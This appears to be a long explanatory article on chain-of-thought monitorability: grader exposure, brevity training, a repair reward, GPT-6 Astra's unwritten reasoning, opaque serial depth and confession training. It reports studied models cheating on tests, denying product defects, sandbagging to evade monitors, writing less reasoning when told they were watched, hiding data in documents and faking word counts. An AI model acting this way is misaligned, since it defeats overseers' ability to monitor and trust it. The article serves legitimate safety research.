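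Anthropic admitted that it had found more such leaks after thinking it had removed almost all of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's August 2026 estimates of the share of training episodes affected: 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, and less than 0.3% for Opus 4.6 and 4.8. By Mowshowitz's account, the company believes that the exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed. Anthropic found no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful in other respects.

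OpenAI made a similar disclosure in 2026, shortly after Redwood had praised it for apparently avoiding the problem. Some of the language models that graded its training runs could read the chains. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little harm. Access to the chains had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and a measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain, nearly all with more affected samples than any of the released models had. The properties it measured did not change substantially.

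In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), the reviewer mostly agrees but describes a kind of damage that this evidence would miss. If 0.1% of the affected chains mentioned a desire for power and the grader marked down only those, that would affect about 1.5 episodes in every 100,000, far too few to change the average score. Over a long training run, the model could still learn to stop mentioning this desire, and measured monitorability might not change. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that training suppressed something of this kind. OpenAI's staff thought the example unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

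Accidents with graders may not be the main source of pressure. Mythos Preview was trained partly on transcripts from earlier models, which had themselves learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic says that some models far enough back in this sequence had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Training on the visible answer can also affect the chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that this is largely why Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, since a model that doesn't clearly separate its reasoning from its answer will apply the same habits to both. If he is right, a developer can follow the policy and still end up with less informative chains.

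### Shortening the reasoning

Developers often reward models for brief reasoning because each token takes computing time, and this puts another kind of pressure on the chain of thought. Anwar and colleagues measured the effect of rewarding brevity in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights.

For each training question, the model wrote eight responses. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. If all eight were correct, any response longer than the median also paid a penalty of

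(its length − median length) / (longest length − median length)

If the median were 200 tokens and the longest response 400, a correct response of 300 tokens would earn a reward of 0.5 and the longest would earn nothing. The length penalty applied only if all eight answers were correct, so the model had little reason to be brief on questions it found difficult.

Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then rated each chain from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and legibility (whether a person could fully understand it). The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two ratings, so a chain with 3 for coverage and 4 for legibility scores 3.46.

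After 200 training steps, the average score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, had fallen from 3.794 to 3.480. The average also fell on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and on 60 competition mathematics problems from AIME. On a related test that used GPQA questions, the median length of the chain of thought fell from 681 tokens to 230.

In one example, the model has to choose the one true statement from ten about neural networks. In its shortened chain of thought, it writes only that many of the statements are false and that H is true. The answer is right, but a reader can't tell whether the model considered the other nine.

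Accuracy fell by about 3 points on MMLU-Pro, 6 on GPQA-Diamond and 19 on AIME (from 77.9% to 58.8%). Anwar and colleagues describe the effect as slight, which is fair for MMLU-Pro and perhaps for GPQA-Diamond, but not for AIME. The model had learned to be brief on science questions and evidently stayed brief on mathematics problems that needed more working. Although this reward never depended on the content of the reasoning, it made the model both less capable and harder to monitor.

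### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

To repair the shortened model, Anwar and colleagues trained it further with a reward for chains that make the output predictable. The model writes n chains for the same question x, each followed by an output. For chain zᵢ and its output oᵢ, the reward is

rᵢ = (1 / |oᵢ|) × [ ln p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln( (1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens, and p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) is the probability that the model gives to that output after the question and chain zₖ. The reward compares how likely the output is after its own chain with how likely it is on average after all the chains.

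Suppose there are two chains and the output is the single token "B". If the probability of "B" is 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is ln(0.9/0.5), about 0.59. If both chains are so vague that the probability is 0.5 after either, the reward is ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero. If its own chain points away from "B", so that the probability is 0.1 after that chain and 0.9 after the other, the reward is ln(0.1/0.5), about −1.61.

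On average, this reward estimates the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, given the question. Researchers also use this kind of quantity to measure leakage in concept bottlenecks. The reward needs no examples of good or bad behaviour. It also uses no monitor, so training doesn't teach the model what a particular monitor looks for.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, had worked out what such a reward can and can't guarantee. Let Z be the chain, O the output, X the question, and Y the property that a monitor wants to predict, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Then

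I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The reward increases the left side. Only the first term on the right helps the monitor, and reading the chain can raise the monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)). If the first term is 0.02, for example, the limit is 20 percentage points. A chain that reveals what a program's variables will be called, but not whether the program cheats, adds only to the second term. A chain must therefore contain information about the output to be useful for monitoring, but containing such information doesn't guarantee that it is useful.

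The repair also caps the rewards of the most informative quarter of chains for each question, so that training concentrates on the rest. It limits how far the model may change the outputs that follow a given chain. Without that limit, the model could raise its reward by inventing a private code, like the one that can develop between selector and predictor in a text classifier. It might begin a chain with "Okay" whenever the answer will be B. The limit discourages new codes, but a code the model already had before the repair would not violate it.

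#### What the repair recovered

The table shows the results for the model after 200 steps of shortening, using the looser of two limits on how far outputs could change.

| | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitorability before shortening | 3.794 | 3.958 | 3.869 |
| Monitorability after shortening | 3.480 | 3.872 | 3.628 |
| Share of that loss recovered | 56.3% | 42.4% | 23.6% |
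| Share of token savings kept | 80.2% | 82.2% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy before shortening | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy after shortening | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy after repair | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

On GPQA-Diamond, the repair recovered more than half of the lost monitorability while giving up only a fifth of the savings. In the question about neural networks, the repaired chain goes through all ten statements. The improvements were almost the same size with two other judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The repair also recovered 60.8% of the loss when Anwar and colleagues counted only the worst of four chains for each question.

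Accuracy rose slightly on all three tests, though the gains on GPQA-Diamond and AIME are small for tests with so few questions. When the team applied the same training to the original, unshortened model, accuracy stayed within a point on the first two tests and rose from 77.9% to 80.8% on AIME. The repair therefore did not measurably reduce capability, but it lengthened the chains and required extra training. Without the limit on outputs, however, the repaired model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was only 27.4%, and its chains were almost four times as long.

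#### Is it just longer text?

The improvement might come from length alone, since a longer chain has more room for the steps a reader needs. To check, Anwar and colleagues trained a version that earned 0.01 points per reasoning token in addition to its task reward. On the shortened model, this crude reward was competitive with theirs. Among chains of similar length (202 to 442 tokens), the repaired model scored 3.50 and the shortened one 3.40. Their more elaborate reward therefore has a small advantage at similar length, but much of the recovery probably came from letting the model write more.

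Length explains much less in their other experiments. Two of these used models that had already learned to misbehave and hide it. One model wrote programs that passed the visible tests without solving the problem, and the other, a customer-support model, denied known product defects.

| | Coding model, before | Coding model, after | Support model, before | Support model, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
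| How often it misbehaved | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of misbehaviour that a monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Rewarding the coding model for length instead made its chains about as long as the repair did, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. Even after the repair, the monitor missed more than 60% of the coding model's remaining cheats.

In the coding experiment, Anwar and colleagues also tested directly whether the output depends on the chain. They gave the repaired model's chains to the original model and had it write the programs. It solved 47.6% of the problems properly, compared with 12.0% using its own chains and 48.2% for the repaired model. Almost all of the improvement therefore came through the text of the reasoning, which is good evidence that the programs depended on it.

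A third set of experiments began with a small reasoning model that nobody had deliberately damaged. A monitor read part of each chain and predicted whether the model's response to a harmful request would be safe. On the HarmBench benchmark, the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, though the chains became shorter. Rewarding length lowered balanced accuracy to 58.6%.

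#### Is it just a copy of the answer?

The model could also make its output predictable by writing the final answer into its chain of thought. Copies of the answer appeared in 34.7% of the coding model's chains after the repair, but in no more than 15.2% of chains in the shortening and safety experiments. Deleting the copies hardly changed the results. In the coding experiment, the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell only from 37.4% to 35.6%.

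The reward does little to discourage copying, however. On 50 GPQA questions, Anwar and colleagues replaced the repaired model's chains with the answer alone. The average reward was 0.103 per token of output, compared with 0.100 for the original chains, a difference well within the margin of error. Keeping the reasoning and adding the answer at the end gave a slightly higher average than either. So the reward gives the model no clear reason to write out its steps once the answer is in the text. The repaired models still wrote them out, perhaps because they had already learned to reason that way.

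### What the reward does not make honest

Predicting the output is easier than explaining it, as the planted answers show. Suppose a question contains the hint "the answer is C", and one chain admits to following the hint while another argues for C on invented grounds. If both make C equally likely, they earn the same reward, because the formula measures information beyond what is in the question, and the question includes the hint. This training can therefore make the answer causally depend more on the chain without making the chain a complete explanation.

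Anwar and colleagues tested whether individual steps matter more after the repair. They cut each chain off at successive points and looked for stretches that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Before shortening, 41.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's chains on GPQA-Diamond contained at least one such stretch. Shortening lowered this to 37.4%, and the repair raised it back to 41.9%. The recovery is encouraging, but the uncertainty is about 6 or 7 points either way, so these differences could be chance. In more than half of the chains, even from the original model, the test found no stretch with a clear effect of that size.

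After training, the chains of thought agreed with the responses more often on the safety benchmarks, but their measured influence on the responses did not increase. Fewer chains described a plan to comply with a harmful request before a response that didn't comply. This consistency helps a monitor whether or not the plan caused the response.

### Leave the chain alone or train it?

Taken literally, the Frontier Model Forum's advice would rule out this repair, which trains the chain of thought for a purpose other than better outputs. One reason for caution is that if training rewards monitorable reasoning, a high monitorability score may show only that the training reached its target. Anwar and colleagues partly address this concern, because the judges and monitors that found improvements were not used in the reward. But these later tests would be less independent if a developer kept changing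 the reward until the scores improved.

The argument for training the chain of thought is that leaving it alone doesn't preserve it. Rewards for brevity, training on transcripts from older models and habits learned from visible answers all change the reasoning, even when no one rewards or penalises its content. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues found that models can start to obscure their reasoning even when training puts no pressure on the chain. Developers can't reverse this loss just by avoiding mistakes.

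The two positions conflict less if the danger of a reward depends on what it discourages the model from writing. A penalty on unwanted thoughts discourages honesty, because the model can avoid the penalty by not writing them down. Rewards for using one language or for producing predictable outputs don't have this effect. A reward for brevity falls in between, since it penalises every step equally, including those a reader needs. On this evidence, the ban makes most sense for rewards that depend on whether a chain contains something the developer dislikes, and it is too broad if it also forbids repairing a chain that shortening has damaged. Another possible repair is to directly reward chains that lead a monitor to the right verdict, though Anwar and colleagues report that earlier attempts brought only limited and inconsistent gains.

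Anwar and colleagues also measured how often the model could obey instructions about how to write its reasoning, an ability that could help a model hide things. After adjusting for length, the rate rose from 3.2% before shortening to 6.1% after it, and the repair did not reverse the increase (7.0%). These rates are low, and the adjustment relies on a formula estimated from other models, but the results suggest that a chain can regain its content and still be easier to manipulate than it was before shortening.

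No one has reported using this kind of repair on a leading commercial model. The largest model in the study was GPT-OSS-120B, and each task ended after a single answer. The reward would take much more compute on agent tasks with hundreds of steps, because the model would have to score alternative chains at every step. Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether the gains would survive further training or a model that actively tries to evade its monitors. How much training pressure it takes to reduce monitorability is just as uncertain. Redwood Research points out that a commercial training run may be so large that even a tiny affected fraction exceeds the total training in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability declines.

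## GPT-6 Astra and reasoning that is not written down

A chain of thought can also become less informative because the model has less need to write one. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. If chains of thought become less informative as models improve, keeping them informative may mean giving up some of the improvement.

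### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which another model, the monitor, answers a question about how Astra carried out a task, such as whether a planted hint influenced its answer or whether it cheated on a coding task. OpenAI scores the monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears, as in *Monitoring Monitorability*, its 2025 paper on such tests. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

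Monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most chain lengths. The main reason is that Astra writes shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly empty, which leave out the evidence a monitor needs. In three kinds of test, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. The gap remained in two other kinds, where planted information shifted Astra's answers but the reasons in its chain looked independent of that information. Earlier researchers had found the same failure with planted hints.

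Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, partly because Astra was worse at hiding violations. In one test, both models smuggled confidential figures into a document. Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments. OpenAI notes that Astra was no less inclined than Sol to hide the violation.

### Answers without a chain of thought

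OpenAI also prevented Astra from reasoning in text and found that it could still do many more tasks than earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured this ability on competition mathematics. It used each model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to solve the problems that the model solves half the time. Without a chain of thought, Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes.

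AISI warns that the figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. An outside analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, gives a probable horizon of 15 to 40 minutes and a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even the bottom of that range is more than twice Sol's figure.

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can't catch harmful behavior if the model writes no reasoning about it. OpenAI tested this with sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Instructions to sandbag lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% on multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. A model can evidently choose a wrong answer on purpose with little or no written planning.

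In most of the tests where Astra evaded monitors, it had been told to misbehave. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol when nobody asks it to. But in one experiment, Astra showed some evasion without being told to evade. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server, and a monitor of the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra that its chain of thought was monitored, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks had no chain of thought. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught them all.

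### Control over the wording

Another warning sign is controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about how it writes its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, reported that 13 models followed such instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but continued to break it.

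Six months later, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Comparisons need chains of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. In one example, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Its chain described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and it answered correctly.

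The example suggests why OpenAI found that controllability rose together with the ability to answer without a chain of thought. Astra could recall the official's name without writing anything down, so it could write about mugs instead. A model could not write only about mugs and still solve a problem that needs twenty lines of written algebra.

OpenAI also tested this limit by giving Astra a programming task and a secret mathematics problem, and telling it to hide the numerical answer in its code. Each problem took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved them alongside the programming task, but a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always detected this. OpenAI concluded that Astra can't conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text. Detection was easier than it would be for most monitors, because this one was instructed to look for irrelevant mathematics.

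### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The limit comes from how a transformer works. To produce a token, it runs through its layers in order. Each layer can use what lower layers computed, for this token and for earlier ones, but not what higher layers computed. The calculation for one token can therefore have only as many consecutive stages as the network has layers. To build on a result from the last layer, the model has to write a token, which re-enters the network at the first layer. Korbak and colleagues based much of their hope for monitoring on this point, since long chains of dependent steps have to go through text that people can read.

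A model's opaque serial depth is the number of consecutive steps it can complete without passing through something readable. Suppose a toy transformer has four layers, each of which can do one step, and a problem takes ten steps that each depend on the one before. The model does four steps, writes down the result, does four more, writes again, and does the last two. The table compares this transformer with two modified designs.

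| Design | Path through the layers | Opaque serial depth | Results it must write on the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → text | 4 | 2 |
| Middle layers looped three times | 1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4 → text | 8 | 1 |
| Hidden state passed forward | 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1 → … | grows with every token | 0 |

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before writing each token, which multiplies the depth by a roughly fixed amount. The third design sends the numbers from the last layer into the next step, alongside the written token or instead of it. Over 1,000 tokens, the toy model could then carry out 4,000 consecutive steps with no readable result in between. Its text might look the same as before, but its computation would no longer depend on it.

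Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the idea of opaque serial depth, and Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) turned it into a stricter measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a Redwood Research paper. They treat the computation as a circuit of small operations, each of which combines two numbers into one, and look for the longest path that avoids every readable point. Adding 4,096 numbers in pairs takes 12 operations in a row, and adding 8,192 takes only one more. This helps explain why the measure depends mostly on how many layers a model has and much less on how wide they are.

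A point in the circuit counts as readable if it meets three conditions. The model must have learned to produce human-understandable output there by imitating human material, its possible outputs must still be the tokens it learned that way, and developers must not have changed the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect the count, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible in practice. The measure therefore gives a rough ceiling on how much step-by-step reasoning can stay hidden, not an estimate of how much actually does. Its advantage is that developers can calculate it from the design alone, before training begins.

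By this measure, the depth of openly available models has grown slowly in recent years. But training can improve a model's unwritten reasoning without adding layers. The model may learn to run parts of a calculation in parallel, or to recall a result that an earlier model had to derive.

### What improves unwritten reasoning

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looked for the causes of the decline. As proxies for monitorability, it used what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well the model can control the chain's wording. OpenAI found that models reasoned better without a chain of thought after some architectural changes and when the pretrained model had lower perplexity. Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models could increase control over the wording.

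Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Lowering it is the basic aim of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

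Pretraining plausibly explains the link with unwritten reasoning. Suppose a training document lists six prices, then says "which comes to" and gives the total. The writer used a calculator, so the steps aren't on the page. A model that can add the prices within its layers will give the right number a higher probability, so pretraining rewards silent arithmetic whenever a document skips the working.

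draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiled further evidence and also found a strong correlation between low perplexity and the ability to work without a chain of thought. Models with lower perplexity usually differ in other ways too, such as size and training data, so a correlation across models can't show that better prediction is the only cause. It does suggest that a developer who simply builds a better pretrained model should expect it to need less written reasoning.

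The findings on controllability are less consistent. In the March study, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut a small open model's controllability by more than a factor of ten. In Astra, controllability rose during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating why when it released the model. Controllability also doesn't simply follow capability. In October, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, had more control over its chain of thought than any current model. Nobody had noticed at its release because the test didn't exist yet. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, says another possible cause is that training data may now contain many descriptions of AI companies monitoring chains of thought.

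OpenAI calls its two proxies imperfect, but it concluded from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. AISI reported a similar trend in December. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), its tests of models before release indicate that several of the properties that make them monitorable are weakening. Avoiding rewards and penalties on the content of the chain of thought therefore removes only one threat to legible reasoning, which can also decline through ordinary progress in pretraining.

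### The dispute over architecture

Press reports described Astra as a looped transformer, and much of the argument that followed was about this design. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared OpenAI's example would make looping normal and that other companies would take it further, until models reasoned in steps that no human could read. Their concern was not necessarily that looping had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

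Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the computational depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra is far from the third design in the table. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

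These positions are compatible, since Pachocki was describing one company's present models and Kokotajlo was worried about where the industry is heading. Pachocki gave a ratio rather than an actual depth, so outsiders can't use his statement to compare Astra with other companies' models. The statement would also be true of a model almost twice as deep as GPT-4, and nobody has shown how much unwritten reasoning a doubling would add.

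In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes do not account for the change in controllability. *Astra is hard to monitor* reads this as also covering Astra's stronger unwritten reasoning, which the statement doesn't mention. OpenAI's November study lists some architectural changes among those that improve unwritten reasoning, and draganover argues that looping can add to the effect of lower perplexity. The jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes may therefore come partly from architectural changes and partly from better pretraining, but the published evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

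Disclosure would help settle this. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to track and report the opaque serial depth of their models, and to say when they train a model on the output of a much deeper one, because the shallower model might pick up habits such as hiding messages in its text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks for measurements of the chains of thought, including how natural and faithful they are and how much they help a monitor. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses the full set. Both kinds of information are useful, because a shallow model can still write misleading chains, and a developer whose current model scores well could still adopt a deeper design later.

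Although Pachocki disagrees with the critics, he shares much of their concern. He co-authored Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper, which Constantin (2026) points out, in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing". He blamed smarter pretrained models, better control over reasoning, and the way models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes them harder to separate from the reasoning that developers want to leave unsupervised.

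### The price of keeping reasoning in text

One way to keep reasoning readable is to have the model write more of it. OpenAI found in 2025 that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though this takes extra computation. The Astra results partly support this approach, since much of the gap with Sol closed when the chains of thought were longer. Longer chains wouldn't help where the written reasons are misleading, and a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may pad its chain with text it doesn't need.

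Ruling out designs that pass hidden states forward would mean giving up whatever capability those designs turn out to offer. A limit on looping is harder to set, because looping adds depth in small amounts and there is no obvious point at which to stop. Holding unwritten reasoning at its present level would sacrifice the most capability. If that reasoning improves whenever text prediction improves, a developer might have to stop making better pretrained models, which are a main source of general progress.

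OpenAI has not chosen that option. Pachocki told reporters that the company would have to extend chain-of-thought monitoring, add other methods such as monitoring models' internal activity, or find ways to make models write more (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). In the system card, OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

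## Training a model to report on its own behaviour

When a chain of thought reveals too little, a developer can ask the model afterward what it did. The reply is no more reliable than the model's other text unless training rewards true reports. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt at such training from a paper by Manas Joglekar and colleagues.

### Confessions

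The team trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model from 2025, to write a second text after its answer, called a confession. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The model receives a task, reasons about it and answers. One reward covers the answer's correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and compliance with instructions.
2. A system message then asks the model for a confession.
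3. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction that its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, based on how complete the list is, how accurate the assessment is, and how well the confession covers the uncertainties.
5. The training algorithm applies this score only to the confession. The reward for the answer stays the same whatever the model confesses.

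In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its chain of thought that exact counts were hard to ensure. It then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that doesn't count the words. In its confession, it listed the word counts as an instruction it had failed to follow.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks unlike those in training, designed to provoke it to make up facts, cheat, disobey instructions and scheme. On average, the model misbehaved without admitting it in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it behaved well. The share of misbehaviour it failed to admit therefore depends on how often it misbehaved. In 1,000 cases, 44 unadmitted failures would be 8.8% of the total if the model failed 500 times, but 44% if it failed 100 times.

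The opposite error is to confess to something that didn't happen. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved well, it rarely confessed to bad behaviour even before training, and training changed little. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. The training therefore helped mostly by reducing missed admissions.

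The effect on the main task is less clear. OpenAI's announcement mentions a control model trained the same way but without confessions, which is the right baseline, but doesn't report how the two models' answers compared. Rewarding answers and confessions separately doesn't guarantee that the answers stay the same, because the same weights produce both.

### Why the report needs its own reward

Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, and a report on how it did so. It can solve the problem, or it can cheat by writing code that passes only those tests. If a single reward covers the program and the report, a grader gives 1 point when the tests pass and the report mentions no cheating. If the rewards are separate, the program earns 1 point for passing the tests and the report earns 1 point for being true.

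| | One reward, honest report | One reward, dishonest report | Separate rewards, honest report | Separate rewards, dishonest report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solves the problem | 1 | 0 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 |
| Cheats on the tests | 0 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 |

When one reward covers both the answer and the report, a model that has cheated can earn it only by lying. Rewarding the two separately makes an honest report earn more than a dishonest one, whether or not the model cheated. Cheating still earns as much as solving the problem, so confessions can expose bad behaviour but don't prevent it, as OpenAI acknowledges. If a developer used the confessions to lower the reward for the answers, a model that cheated would again earn more by lying.

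The report's score also must not raise the reward for the answer, because training could then favour forms of cheating that are easy to confess accurately.

### When honesty doesn't pay

The table assumes that the judge always recognises a true report. In practice the judge is a language model, and it usually has no record of what happened. Honest admissions get a higher reward on average than false denials only if the judge is more likely to accept them.

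Barak and colleagues expect this to hold for most deliberate cheating, because a cheat is easy to admit and the admission is easy to check. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a cheat, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. Denying the cheat might also fool the judge of the confession half the time, but the judge will probably accept an admission more often, because the model can point to the line of code that games the tests.

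OpenAI tested this in the word-count task by using a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to write answers that fooled the judge, which became worse at spotting failures. But the confessions became more accurate under the same judge, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures. This is good evidence for the argument, but only for faults that a weak judge can confirm once someone points them out.

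Some faults are harder to confirm. A model might deliberately give a client poor advice, then confess to a small omission and say that nothing worse happened. To check that claim, the judge would have to examine the whole answer, which is as hard as grading it. Then p could be lower than q, in which case training would teach the model to hide major faults by confessing to minor ones.

It may also be hard to train a better judge. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on known lies by open models. On new kinds of cases, the detectors barely beat models that had only been given instructions, and larger models with instructions often beat the detectors. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to check before training whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support, though its experiments used only small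 models.

A confession can reveal a shortcut the model recognised, but even with a perfect judge it can't reveal a calculation error the model didn't detect. OpenAI found that almost all missed admissions came from ambiguous instructions or undetected mistakes.

#### What a confession leaves out

A confession covers whether the model followed its instructions, which may not explain why it acted as it did. In one of Barak and colleagues' tests, the model read that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Training seemed to make confessions worse on this test. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did so to keep its score down. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but an explanation of the wrong answers would have to include the motive.

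They also gave monitors the confession instead of the chain of thought or alongside it. Many of the tests asked whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer. Monitors often did worse with confessions on these tests, probably because using a hint does not necessarily break an instruction. On some other tests, confessions helped. Confessions also worked when the model had answered without any chain of thought, so they might still be useful for models like GPT-6 Astra that write down little of their reasoning.

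### Teaching a model to explain its own computations

A judge has to guess whether a confession is true, but an experiment can settle some questions about a model's workings. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the results of interpretability experiments as correct answers. They asked three kinds of question about a model:

- What kind of text activates a particular internal feature? The answer might be "city names".
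- If part of the model's internal activity while reading "Paris is the capital of" were replaced with activity from "Rome is the capital of", would its answer change, and to what?
- If a hint were removed from a multiple-choice question, would the model's answer change, and to what?

The team ran each experiment on the original model, wrote the result as a short sentence, and trained a copy of the model to answer the question with that sentence. They then trained other models on the same questions to see whether a model explains itself better than another model can explain it. The table shows how often the explanation was exactly right for the second and third kinds of question.

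| Model and experiment | Trained copy of the model | Other model, trained | Model itself, untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, replaced activity | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, removed hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, replaced activity | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, removed hint | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

The other model was Llama for Qwen and Qwen for Llama. The trained copy did best in all four rows, and the untrained model was almost useless. Before training, Qwen predicted only 8.6% of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, but removing it changed the answer on about two thirds of the test questions. Training therefore reduced the same failure seen when chains of thought leave out a planted answer.

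The copy's advantage may not come from looking inward. To predict what Qwen would answer without a hint, a copy of Qwen can ignore the hint and answer the question itself. Llama can't do this as well because it often gives different answers. In the other experiment, Qwen still scored 59.9% when the team trained it without showing it the replacement activity. Llama saw the activity and scored nearly six points lower, so Qwen kept more than half of its ten-point lead.

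The results for internal features also suggest that a model's similarity to the one it describes matters more than whether the two are the same model. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for describing that model's features, but its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and its chat version 77.1. Qwen scored 70.3. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when its internal activity was aligned with the smaller model's before training. For Gemma-2-9B, the chat version scored 57.1 at explaining the base model, compared with 43.5 for a copy of the base model.

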